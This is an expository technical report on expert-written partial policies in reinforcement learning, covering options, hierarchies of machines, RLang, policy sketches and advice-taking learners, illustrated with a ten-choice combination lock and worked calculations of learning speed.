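# Expert-written partial policies in reinforcement learning: options, policy priors and the value of incomplete knowledge

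## What a partial policy is and how its help is measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. An agent that learns from scratch acts more or less at random until some action earns reward, which is slow on hard tasks and sometimes hopeless. Often, though, a person already knows part of the solution. An engineer may know that a robot has to reach a door before opening it, or may have a rough controller that keeps the robot upright most of the time. A partial policy is a program that uses such knowledge to fix some of the agent's behaviour and leaves the agent to learn the rest. It can speed up learning or make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, but it can also slow learning down if the knowledge has gaps or errors.

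### The learning problem

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a transition rule $p(s'|s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many tasks run in episodes, each of which starts afresh and ends when the agent enters a terminal state.

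A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow a given moment:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

A discount factor below 1 favours quick solutions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17.

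The value function $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An agent that knew $Q^*$, the Q-function of the best possible policy, could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in every state.

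Q-learning estimates $Q^*$ from experience. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the agent makes the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a fresher one, built from the reward just received and the value of the best next action. Q-learning can use steps that any policy produced, including a policy that a person wrote, and much of the later material depends on this.

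The agent also has to try actions that currently look bad. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, it takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability $1-\epsilon$ and a random action with probability $\epsilon$.

Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through values and adjust the policy's own parameters $\theta$ (usually the weights of a neural network) in the direction that raises the expected return $J(\theta)$:

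$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \gamma^{k-1} G_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k|s_k)\Big]$$

REINFORCE, the simplest such method, plays an episode and then makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the return that followed.

### A lock with ten choices

The running example is a lock that opens after ten correct binary choices in a row. A wrong choice ends the episode, and the only reward is 1, earned when the lock opens. This is an extreme case of sparse reward, meaning reward that arrives only when the agent completes the task. An agent choosing at random opens the lock with probability $1/2^{10}$, or once in 1,024 episodes on average.

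Theorists have used such locks for decades. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces the idea back at least to Koenig and Simmons, and *ReversedQ* (2026) still tests algorithms on a version with two locks, where an algorithm can easily settle for the lock with a reward of 0.25 when the other has a reward of 1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) concludes that, on the lock with two actions and $H$ steps, a method that does not adapt its exploration needs on the order of $2^H$ episodes.

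Q-learning does no better than random play here, at least at first. If all its estimates start at zero, a failed episode leaves them unchanged, as *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* points out. Even the first success teaches it little, because the basic update moves value back by only one state at a time. In Murphy's example of a short corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, the first episode gives the step next to the goal a value of 1, the second gives the step before it 0.9, and the third gives the one before that 0.81. On the lock, the agent must again make nine right choices by chance to update the ninth state, then eight to update the eighth, and so on. If it breaks ties at random, the expected total is $1{,}024 + 512 + \dots + 2 = 2{,}046$ episodes before its preferred actions open the lock. Updates that span several steps or replay stored experience shorten the wait after the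 first success, but not the 1,024 episodes expected to reach it.

How the agent breaks ties can dominate the result. Suppose it picks action 0 whenever two estimates are equal, explores with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and faces a lock whose code has five ones. It then chooses a one with probability only 0.05, and the expected wait for the first success rises to about 4 million episodes. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) makes the general point that greedy actions on combination locks undo the progress of exploration, so epsilon-greedy is no better than random exploration and is likely worse.

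Policy gradients stall for a similar reason. A failed episode has a return of zero, so every term in the REINFORCE update is zero. *Curious Explorer* (2021) describes the same effect on related chains, where gradients estimated from samples vanish under random exploration. However, the first success helps REINFORCE more than it helps one-step Q-learning, because it raises the probability of all ten right choices at once.

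The figure of 1,024 episodes is for undirected search, so a program that needs fewer has not necessarily beaten every method that learns from scratch. An agent that remembers which choice ended an episode, and never repeats it, loses at most one episode per position. It opens the lock by the eleventh episode at the latest, and by the sixth on average. In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) use the term "deep exploration" for methods that accept losses now for the sake of what they can learn several steps later. Efficient algorithms of this kind exist for problems small enough to list every state in a table. Realistic tasks have far too many states for that, and many successful systems have relied on undirected exploration and enormous quantities of data.

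### Options

A person's knowledge often concerns stretches of behaviour rather than single actions. The usual way to write such knowledge down comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They define an option as a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

- the initiation set $I \subseteq S$, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy $\pi$, which chooses actions while the option runs;
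- the termination condition $\beta(s)$, the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$.

Their example is an option for opening a door. Its initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. When an option stops, an upper-level policy, called the policy over options, picks the next one. An ordinary action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the upper level can choose between single actions and longer routines. Some options need a time limit in case they never reach their goal. The termination condition must then depend on how long the option has been running as well as on the current state.

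One person doesn't have to write all three parts of an option. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) observe in *Discovering Temporal Structure* that researchers commonly specify only the parts they care about and fill in the others with defaults, such as letting the option start anywhere or stopping it after a fixed number of steps. A person can also deliberately write the start and stop conditions and leave the policy blank, which produces a learnable option.

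### Four ways for knowledge to be incomplete

A learnable option is an example of *structure without behaviour*. The program divides the task into parts and can detect when each part is finished, but it doesn't specify any actions. On the lock, such a program might end the first sub-task after the fifth right choice. The agent still has to find all ten choices, but it can practise the first five separately.

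The opposite case is a program that names actions but is *silent in some states*. Sutton and colleagues mention a handcrafted policy for docking a robot with its battery charger, which its author defines only for states where the charger is in sight. Elsewhere the program has no advice, and the agent knows that it has none. If a program gives the first seven choices of the lock correctly and is silent on the last three, random play in the gap succeeds once in eight episodes. (Murphy uses the phrase "optimal partial policy" for something else: a policy that covers only the states an agent can reach from its starting point. Such a policy leaves out nothing the agent needs.)

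A program may instead give *wrong actions in some states*, which is much more dangerous than giving no action, because nothing marks those actions as wrong. Klissarov and colleagues describe a ready-made skill for opening doors that saves an agent from learning the motor control but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. In the lock example, a program with nine right choices and one wrong one is useless to an agent that always follows it, but very useful to an agent that can overrule it, because only one choice needs correcting.

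Finally, a program may give *coarse actions everywhere*. A hand-tuned controller for a balancing robot might always push in the right direction but with the wrong force, so the agent has to refine its action in every state. Choices on the lock are binary and can't be nearly right, so the closest equivalent is a program that makes the right choice with probability 0.8 at every step. It succeeds in $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%, of episodes.

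Real programs combine these faults. A controller can give coarse guidance in most states, wrong guidance in a few and none in the rest. RLang, a language described in the next section, lets a person state several kinds of partial knowledge in one program.

### Measuring the help

This report uses three measures of help: the return at the start of training, the number of steps the agent needs to reach a chosen threshold, and the final return. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009), a survey of agents that carry knowledge from one task to another, calls these jumpstart, time to threshold and asymptotic performance. The measures work equally well when the knowledge comes from a person.

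They can disagree sharply, as the lock example shows. In the table, $\gamma = 1$, so expected return equals the probability of success, and the agent chooses at random wherever the program specifies no action.

| Program | Success rate before any learning | Average episodes to first reward, without learning | Best success rate if the agent never overrules the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
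| Marks the halfway point only | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| Right for seven steps, then silent | 12.5% | 8 | 100% |
| Right for nine steps, wrong for one | 0% | never | 0% |
| Right with probability 0.8 at each step | 10.7% | 9.3 | 10.7% |

The silent program and the coarse one perform almost equally well at the start of training, but very differently by the end unless the agent can depart from the coarse program's advice. The halfway mark does not improve initial performance, so any help it provides must come through learning.

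Taylor and Stone find a weakness in every measure. The starting return does not measure learning. The final return may take impractically long to establish, and two methods can reach the same final return after very different amounts of data. Time to threshold depends on a perhaps arbitrary choice of threshold. Over a long enough run, total reward favours a very slow learner that ends slightly higher, even though it seems to combine the other three measures. The ratio of one learner's total to another's can change even when neither behaves differently. If an assisted agent collects 1,000 units and an unassisted one 500, the relative gain is 100%, but a constant bonus in every episode that adds 500 units to both totals reduces it to 50%. Taylor and Stone recommend reporting several measures together, which seems right.

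The measured saving also depends on whether one counts episodes or steps. Random play on the lock usually fails early, so its episodes last two steps on average, and 1,024 of them take about 2,050 steps. With the seven-step program, an episode lasts 8.75 steps on average, and eight episodes take 70. The program therefore reduces the number of episodes by a factor of 128 but the number of steps by a factor of only 29. On a real robot, where each step takes time, the factor of 29 is the better measure.

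Chance can also hide a program's effect. About one random run in twenty opens the lock within its first 53 episodes, while another one in twenty still hasn't opened it after 3,000. Comparing a single run with a program to a single run without it would therefore show almost nothing. Murphy warns that reinforcement learning experiments generally have very high variance, and repeats the advice to report the mean of the middle half of the results with an estimate of its uncertainty.

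A measure of help can also count the experience used to acquire the knowledge. Taylor and Stone distinguish a comparison of total time, which includes the assisted agent's earlier training, from one that treats earlier training as a "sunk cost" and counts only time on the new task. Most of the methods they surveyed were evaluated the second way, which makes the help look larger. The same choice applies to a partial policy if its author collected data, ran simulations or watched failed attempts before writing it. If the agent needs 200 episodes with the program and 1,000 without it, but the author used 900 episodes to get the program right, then writing the program took 100 more episodes than it saved. Klissarov and colleagues report a similar problem with agents that discover their own sub-tasks, where finding the structure can take more interaction than solving the task would have.

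Hours of programming are harder to account for, because nobody can convert them into training steps. A fair report states them separately, along with any tuning that only the assisted agent received. It also includes the score of the program running alone, without learning. Without that baseline, the learning algorithm would get the credit even when a person had done nearly all the work by writing down nine of the lock's ten choices. The programming effort is easiest to justify when several tasks can share the program, because the hours are then spread across them.

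## Programs that tell a learner part of what to do

How many hours a partial policy takes to write depends largely on the language. Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLang* that the person who programs the learning algorithm usually also codes the knowledge, ad hoc and in the same general-purpose language. Such code is hard to reuse with another algorithm, and people who understand the task but not the algorithm cannot write it. Since the 1990s, researchers have designed languages specifically for expressing this knowledge. These languages differ in how much an author can leave out and in whether the agent may override what the author put in.

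### Advice inside the value function

Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, let a person watch a Q-learning agent as it trains and offer suggestions at any time. The agent's Q-function is a neural network that estimates the value of each action from a description of the state. Each suggestion is a short program. Nandivada (2000), in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on an earlier paper by Maclin and Shavlik, gives two examples from a simple video game. One rule recommends moving east and then north when an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The other recommends repeatedly pushing and moving east as long as enemies surround the agent and it has room to push something east.

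The system translates each of these rules into extra hidden units, the internal nodes of the network, instead of having the agent execute the rule directly. These units influence the estimated values of the recommended actions. A plan with several steps requires memory, so the network also receives some of its own earlier activity as input. Q-learning then adjusts the new connections along with the old ones, so poor advice should gradually lose its influence.

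In the experiment that Nandivada describes, agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one of four pieces of advice and trained for 2,000 more. Their average total reward was between 1.72 and 2.01, compared with 1.32 for agents that trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Advice about eliminating enemies raised the average number of captures from 0.15 to 0.44, and advice about being surrounded raised survival time from 32.7 actions to 46.2. Agents reached about the same reward whether the advice came at the start or after 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. All four pieces of advice were good, however, so these results provide little evidence about how quickly further training overcomes bad advice.

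Advice about values also needs numbers, and most people have no idea what the Q-value of an action should be. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Giving Advice about Preferred Actions to Reinforcement Learners Via Knowledge-Based Kernel Regression*, ran into this problem in simulated soccer. Their earlier rules required the author to write, for example, that shooting has a value of at least 1 when the player is within 15 metres of the goal and has a wide enough angle. The newer rules only require the author to prefer shooting to passing in those positions. If $x$ is a list of numbers describing the position, and $Bx \le d$ expresses the conditions of the rule, the advice is

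$$Bx \le d \;\Rightarrow\; Q_p(x) - Q_n(x) \ge \beta$$

where $p$ is the preferred action, $n$ is the other action and $\beta$ is the margin between them.

The learner may violate this inequality at a price. It chooses its Q-functions to minimise

$$\text{complexity} + C \times \text{error on experience} + \mu_1 \lVert z \rVert_1 + \mu_2 \zeta$$

where the slack variables $z$ and $\zeta$ measure how far the advice goes unmet, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ set the price. The choice of $C$ matters more than it might seem. Maclin and colleagues set it to 100 divided by the number of training examples, which penalises the average error instead of the total. The weight of experience relative to advice therefore stays the same however many games the agent plays. With these settings a mistaken rule would keep some of its pull indefinitely, unless someone also reduced $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ over time.

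### Programs with open choices

Advice rules cover particular situations. Parr and Russell, in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, have the author write a program for the agent's whole behaviour and leave gaps in it. They call such a program a hierarchical abstract machine, or HAM. It consists of flowcharts, called machines, with four kinds of node:

- an action state carries out an action in the environment;
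- a call state runs another machine as a subroutine;
- a choice state offers several next steps and leaves the agent to learn which to take;
- a stop state returns control to the machine that made the call.

A very simple machine might repeatedly choose between right and down, which rules out every policy that ever moves up or left. Parr and Russell tested a more elaborate program, which guides an agent through a maze of about 3,600 states with obstacles in the corridors. The top level chooses a direction at each intersection. The next level moves the agent along the corridor and, at an obstacle, chooses among four strategies, two that back away and two that follow the wall. The lowest level turns each strategy into single moves. Backing away works on every obstacle in this maze but can waste time, while following the wall fails on some concave obstacles. The programmer knows this but does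 not know which strategy is best at a given obstacle, so the program leaves that choice to the learner.

A choice point is a state of the environment paired with a choice state of the program. The pairing is necessary because the agent may reach the same square of the maze while running different routines, and the best decision may differ. The agent learns values only at choice points. Suppose it makes choice $a$ at choice point $w$, and the program then runs for $k$ steps until it reaches another choice point $w'$. The agent adds up the discounted reward $R$ along the way and makes the update

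$$Q(w,a) \leftarrow Q(w,a) + \eta\,[\,R + \gamma^k \max_{a'} Q(w',a') - Q(w,a)\,]$$

This is the ordinary Q-learning update with everything between two choices treated as one long step.

Suppose the author knows seven of the choices in the ten-choice lock and makes the other three into choice points. Value then has to travel back through three decisions instead of ten, and the calculation that gave 2,046 episodes for one-step Q-learning gives $8 + 4 + 2 = 14$, wherever the three choice points fall in the sequence.

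The gains in the maze were smaller but still large. Ordinary Q-learning needed 9 million iterations to reach the level the agent with the program reached in 270,000. Even after 20 million iterations, Q-learning did not perform as well as that agent. Parr and Russell acknowledge that the speed-up reflects the knowledge in the program. They report no score for the program with its choices made at random, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance came from learning.

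Andre and Russell, in *Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, make such programs easier to write by adding parameters, memory variables, interrupts and aborts. Their example is a robot that delivers mail and patrols a building while keeping its battery charged and its camera lens clean. In a plain HAM, the programmer would have to insert a check for a dirty lens after every state of every machine, but an interrupt lets the programmer write the check once. Parameters let one routine for crossing a room handle all directions and speeds. Their program has 9 machines, while a plain HAM needs 63.

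The program reduces the robot's 38,400 states to 7,816 choice points, and the number of Q-values it must learn from 307,200 to 15,800. The 63-machine version would leave exactly the same choices open and speed up learning by the same amount, so the richer language saves only the programmer's time.

More layers can also add needless decisions. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines by Leveraging Internal Transitions* (Bai and Russell, 2017) notes that deep hierarchies often contain transitions in which one machine calls another while the environment stays unchanged. Their algorithm discovers these transitions automatically.

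### The best policy that the program allows

Let $\Pi_H$ be the set of policies consistent with a program $H$, meaning those that the agent can produce by filling in the open choices. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it achieves the highest expected return in that set. Because $\Pi_H$ is a subset of all policies,

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_H} V_\pi(s_0) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} V_\pi(s_0)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. The two sides are equal if the program permits at least one policy that is optimal for the whole task. Otherwise the gap between them is the permanent cost of the program.

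Andre and Russell prove that Q-learning at choice points converges to a hierarchically optimal policy with probability 1, given suitable conditions on the learning rate. Extending an argument by Parr and Russell, they first combine the program and the task into a larger decision process whose states include both the state of the environment and the current position in the program. The program permits only one action in every state that is not a choice point, so they can delete those states and join the steps on either side without changing the return of any permitted policy. Q-learning then works in the usual way on the smaller decision process that remains.

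The guarantee holds even for bad programs. If a program for the lock fixes one wrong choice, every policy consistent with it has a return of zero. All of these policies are then hierarchically optimal, so the agent converges without ever opening the lock.

When Andre and Russell wrote the mail robot's program, they assumed that the robot should patrol whenever it had no mail to deliver. But waiting in the mail room earned more reward, because patrolling delayed deliveries. The navigation routine left the choice of route open, and the agent learned "routes" that stayed in the mail room instead of going to the destination. It found the optimal behaviour because the program allowed more than they had intended. When they tightened the routine so that the robot had to travel to the destination, it learned a worse policy.

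Andre and Russell suggest that designers examine what the agent has learned and revise the program accordingly. This is sensible, but it relies on someone recognising that the behaviour is poor. The tightened program carried out the authors' original plan more faithfully, so someone who still believed in the plan would have had no reason to revise the program.

### Names without definitions

Someone writing a HAM has to describe each routine in enough detail for the agent to run it. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) reduce the program to a list of subtask names. In a crafting game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", followed by a visit to the right crafting station. The agent is not told what wood looks like or when it has collected some.

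The agent creates one sub-policy for each name and runs them in the order listed. Each sub-policy can choose an extra action, "stop", which hands control to the next. Viewed as an option, each sub-policy has an initiation set containing every state, and the agent learns its termination condition. A sketch therefore gives less information than a learnable option, whose author specifies when it stops.

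A sketch is informative because the names in it recur across tasks. If two tasks share the name "get wood", they share a sub-policy, and experience on one helps with the other. For a single lock, a sketch that lists "first half" and "second half" would be almost useless, because the agent would still have to make ten right choices before it received any reward. The sketch would become useful if there were also a shorter lock that opened after the first half, since the agent could learn that sub-policy there and reuse it. Training on short sketches before long ones uses this effect.

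Sketches take very little effort to write. Andreas and colleagues point out that they require no changes to the environment or the reward, and that non-experts can supply them. Since a name has no fixed meaning, a neighbouring sub-policy can learn to perform a step that the writer forgot, but it must still work in every other task that uses it. The agent must follow the names in order and can't return to an earlier sub-policy after that sub-policy has stopped.

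### Programs that can return "unknown"

RLang, by contrast, aims to express anything a person might know about a task. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare it with earlier languages on six kinds of information, including hints about actions, constraints on policies, rewards and the effects of actions, and find that only RLang covers all six. Three of its statements deal directly with behaviour. The examples below are adapted from a crafting game.

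A Policy says what to do under given conditions:

```
Policy main:
    if wood >= 1 and at_workbench:
        Execute use
    elif wood >= 1:
        Execute go_to_workbench
```

Here `wood` is the amount of wood the agent carries, and `at_workbench` is a true-or-false condition that the author defines from the agent's position. `Execute` can name a single action, such as `use`, or another policy, such as `go_to_workbench`. `Execute` works like a return statement, so the first one the program reaches determines what the agent does. This Policy gives no instruction for an agent without wood.

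An Option has the three parts that Sutton and colleagues define:

```
Option build_plank:
    init wood >= 1 and at_workbench
    Execute use
    until plank >= 1
```

In an RLang option, the `init` line gives the initiation set, `Execute` gives the policy and `until` gives the termination condition. RLang's stop conditions are true or false, so they can't express a probability of stopping. To make an option learnable, the programmer leaves its policy undefined. The program for a two-dimensional version of Minecraft does this for four of its seven options.

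The `until` line above is easy to get wrong. A condition that checks only whether the agent has a plank is true from the start if the agent already has one and needs a second. The Minecraft program avoids this by testing the change in the number of planks since the previous step.

An ActionRestriction removes an action:

```
ActionRestriction avoid_lava:
    if (position + [0, 1]) in lava_locations:
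        Restrict up
```

The expression `position + [0, 1]` is the square above the agent. If that square contains lava, the agent may not move up. The statement bans only the action of moving up, so an agent on slippery ground could still slide into the lava while trying to move sideways.

RLang compiles these statements into partial functions, which are undefined for some inputs. When a learning algorithm queries the Policy above in a state with wood, it receives an action or another policy's output. In a state without wood, it receives the special value "unknown", so it can distinguish missing advice from advice to do nothing.

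Advice can also be partly unknown within a single state. Suppose a Policy executes `up` with probability 0.6 and `right` with probability 0.3. RLang requires such probabilities to sum to at most 1 and assigns any remainder, here 0.1, to "unknown". Spreading that 0.1 evenly over all the actions would instead be a definite recommendation to act at random with that probability.

The language doesn't specify what the agent should do with an unknown, so each learning algorithm needs its own rule. For example, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues gave a Q-learning agent in a small lava maze a program that described the rewards and the effects of moves instead of a policy. The agent calculated its starting Q-values from this description and set them to 0 where the program had no information. The program predicted that every move away from a wall would succeed. Although moves failed a third of the time,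 the agent still earned high returns much earlier than one learning from scratch. Part of the difference may be due to exploration, because the informed agent explored at random on 1% of steps and the other agent on 10%.

The researchers also tried R-max, an algorithm that counts how often it has observed each transition and treats its estimate as reliable after 30 observations. They counted the program's prediction as one observation. This makes the strength of the advice explicit, since the program's author could raise that number to express more confidence.

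### Hard constraints, soft advice and mistakes

A hard constraint removes some of the agent's available actions, while soft advice makes an action more likely or more attractive but lets the agent overrule it. The fixed steps of a HAM and RLang's action restrictions are hard, and the rules of Maclin and Shavlik are soft. An RLang Policy could be either, depending on the learning algorithm. In a lunar landing game, for instance, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues let the Policy share control with a learned policy.

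Soft advice lowers early performance when the program is right, but gives the agent a chance to recover when the program is wrong. On the lock, suppose one agent always obeys a complete program and another makes the opposite choice one time in ten. If every choice in the program is right, the first agent opens the lock in every episode, while the second initially succeeds in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of episodes. If one choice is wrong, only the second agent can succeed. It initially does so with probability $0.9^9 \times 0.1$, about once in 26 episodes, and can learn from its success.

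How quickly an agent recovers from bad advice depends on the kind of mistake. In one example, a Q-learner with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$ always takes the action with the highest estimated value. The advice gives each recommended choice a starting value of 1 and each alternative 0.5, but one recommendation is wrong. Each failure lowers the wrong choice's value by 10%. After seven failures it is 0.48, so the agent tries the alternative and opens the lock in the eighth episode.

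Now suppose the advice at that position instead warns against the right choice, setting that choice's value to 0 and leaving the wrong choice at 0.5. Repeated failures lower the wrong choice's value toward 0 but never below it, so the agent will not try the right choice unless it explores at random. Warnings can therefore be harder to unlearn than recommendations, even when both are soft. The soccer experiments of Maclin and colleagues used both kinds. In the older style of advice, three of the six rules specified when players should not move in a certain direction. Players explored at random in 2.5% of their decisions, which gave them some chance to discover a bad warning.

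With a hard constraint, further training can't correct the mistake, because the agent never tries the forbidden action. Its returns level off just as they would at a true optimum. The damage depends on whether the task can be solved another way. The lock can't be, but a ban on a harmless square in a maze may add only a short detour.

Hard constraints make most sense when the author is confident and a single failed trial does serious harm. An agent with only a soft warning about lava may have to fall in several times before its estimates settle. If the same author is much less sure of the best route to the goal, an RLang program can use a restriction for the lava and a Policy for the route, as long as the learning algorithm allows the agent to depart from the Policy.

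## Learning sub-policies from their start and stop conditions

A learnable option has no policy, but its start and stop conditions define the small task of getting from a state in the initiation set to one where the termination condition holds. The agent can practise this task for a separate reward, even if it has not yet earned any reward on the full task.

### Inner and outer learners

Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues train RLang's learnable options at two levels. Each learnable option $o$ has an inner learner, which keeps its own values $Q_o(s,a)$ for single actions. One outer learner keeps values $Q(s,o)$ for starting each option in each state, and these determine the policy over options. Training repeats five steps:

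1. In state $s$, the outer learner picks an option whose initiation set contains $s$.
2. The option chooses actions. If the author wrote its policy, the program supplies them. If not, the inner learner does, with some random exploration.
3. After every action, the inner learner receives a pseudo-reward of 1 if the new state meets the termination condition and 0 otherwise, and updates its values.
4. The option stops when the condition holds or a time limit expires. Running out of time earns no pseudo-reward.
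5. The outer learner updates $Q(s,o)$ from the real reward that arrived while the option ran, and picks again.

The inner update is ordinary Q-learning on the pseudo-reward:

$$Q_o(s,a) \leftarrow Q_o(s,a) + \eta\,[\,d + \gamma(1-d)\max_{a'} Q_o(s',a') - Q_o(s,a)\,]$$

Here $d$ is 1 if $s'$ meets the termination condition and 0 otherwise. When $d=1$, the future term is zero, so nothing that happens after the option stops can influence its policy.

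The outer learner uses semi-Markov Q-learning, where "semi-Markov" means that one decision can last any number of steps. The rule comes from Sutton and colleagues, and Dutta, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring with Sticky Mittens*, restate it. It is Parr and Russell's update between choice points, with options in place of choices:

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \eta\,[\,R + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\,]$$

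Here the option runs for $k$ steps, earns discounted reward $R$ and stops in $s'$, and $o'$ ranges over the options that can start there.

For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.5$, and an option for fetching wood runs for three steps with a reward of $-1$ each. Then $R = -1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -2.71$. If the best option available afterwards has a value of 10, it contributes $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, and the target is $-2.71 + 7.29 = 4.58$. An old estimate of 2 becomes $2 + 0.5 \times (4.58 - 2) = 3.29$.

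The time limit matters most at the beginning, when an inner policy is close to random and could run for thousands of steps without returning control. These early failures also lower the outer learner's value estimates. If an option for fetching wood usually runs out of time, its estimated value will be low and will have to recover once the inner policy improves. A high outer learning rate speeds up this recovery. In their Taxi experiment, Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues set it to 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the inner learners. After five updates, an old estimate retains 3% of its weight at a rate of 0.5, but 59% at a rate of 0.1.

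### The lock in two halves

Suppose a programmer writes two learnable options for the ten-choice lock. The first starts at the beginning and stops after five right choices. The second starts after those five choices and stops when the lock opens. Only one option can start at each point, so the outer learner has nothing to decide.

Random play makes five right choices in a row once in 32 episodes on average. If the agent can repeat a sequence that earned a pseudo-reward, it reaches the halfway point in every later episode and needs about another 32 episodes to complete the second half. The total is about 64 episodes instead of 1,024. One-step Q-learning takes longer because it moves value back only one choice at a time. It needs $32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62$ episodes for each half, or about 120 in total, compared with 2,046 without the options.

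The two options reduce the number of steps by a smaller factor than the number of episodes, because the agent has to replay the first half each time it attempts the second. For an agent that can repeat a successful sequence, they reduce the steps from about 2,050 to about 280, a factor of 7, compared with 16 for episodes.

Splitting a lock of $n$ binary choices into $m$ equal parts reduces the expected search from $2^n$ episodes to roughly $m \times 2^{n/m}$. Five parts of two choices each would need at most 20 episodes on average. The author still hasn't specified any of the right choices, so the whole gain comes from recognising partial success.

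### Stop conditions that hold in the wrong places

A boundary that is not exactly in the middle still saves many episodes. If the author puts it after the third choice instead of the fifth, and the second option starts there, the total rises to $8 + 128 = 136$ episodes, about twice as many as with equal halves but far fewer than 1,024.

A condition that also holds in bad states does much more damage. Suppose the author writes that the first option stops "after five right choices or when the episode ends". This correctly describes when the option stops, but the inner learner receives a pseudo-reward of 1 in both cases. With $\gamma = 0.9$, making five right choices is worth $0.9^4 = 0.66$ at the start, while making a wrong first choice, which ends the episode, is worth 1. The option therefore learns to fail immediately, so it meets its termination condition in every episode but the lock never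 opens.

Dietterich describes a similar mistake in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000). MAXQ divides a task into a hierarchy of sub-tasks and learns separate values for each. In the example, a wall with two doors separates two rooms, and a robot has to travel from the left room to a goal in the right one. Each move gives a reward of −1. The first sub-task ends when the robot leaves the left room, and the second ends when it reaches the goal or leaves the right room. If both endings of the second sub-task count as success, the robot heads for the nearest one, which is a door from almost everywhere in the room. It walks back into the left room, the first sub-task begins again, and the robot loops forever.

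Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and recommends writing two conditions for each sub-task, one for when it stops and one for whether the stop counts as success. Stopping without success carries a large fixed penalty, such as a pseudo-reward of −100. Separating the conditions would also fix the lock program, because the end of an episode would still stop the first option but would no longer earn a pseudo-reward.

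### The best parts may not make the best whole

Even with correct stop conditions, sub-policies can combine badly. Dietterich calls a set of sub-policies recursively optimal if each one is the best for its own sub-task, given the sub-policies it calls. Formally, the policy $\pi_i$ of sub-task $i$ must maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T_i} \gamma^t\,(r_t + \tilde r_{i,t})\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the real reward, $\tilde r_{i,t}$ is the pseudo-reward and $T_i$ is the time at which the sub-task stops. Hierarchical optimality, the standard that Andre and Russell prove for their programs, counts real reward until the end of the whole task. The sum here ends with the sub-task, so it leaves out what the final state is worth to the rest of the plan. As a result,

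$$V_{\text{recursive}}(s_0) \;\le\; V_{\text{hierarchical}}(s_0) \;\le\; V^*(s_0)$$

In the two-room example, the goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. Suppose the robot stands four moves from the upper door and two from the lower. The sub-task of leaving the room gives both doors the same pseudo-reward, so its best policy takes the lower door, which is closer. The whole trip then takes $2 + 6 = 8$ moves, instead of $4 + 2 = 6$ through the upper door. Further training can't correct this, because the policy for leaving the room is already optimal under the pseudo-reward.

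Making the pseudo-reward reflect what happens after the sub-task fixes this. If the pseudo-reward is −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower door, the learner learns to use the correct door. But an expert who knew those numbers would already have solved much of the task. Dietterich cites an algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guessed values, solves the sub-tasks, revises the values and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but because it solves the sub-tasks repeatedly, it isn't always faster than learning without them. A less demanding approach is to write a few versions of the sub-task with different pseudo-rewards and let the learner choose among them.

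Another possibility is to include information about where the agent is going in the sub-task. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains that MAXQ lets a designer do this selectively, by adding the relevant facts to a sub-task's parameters. The agent then has to learn the sub-task separately for each destination. Ignoring the context also makes a sub-policy reusable. A taxi can use the same routine for driving to a given place whether it is fetching a passenger or delivering one, because the best route is the same.

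RLang's inner learners take even less into account than MAXQ's, because they train on the pseudo-reward alone. An inner learner will take a shortcut that saves one step but loses 10 units of real reward. The outer learner's training includes that loss, but it can respond only by starting the option less often. This makes no difference on the lock, because each half can end successfully in only one state and no choice has a separate penalty.

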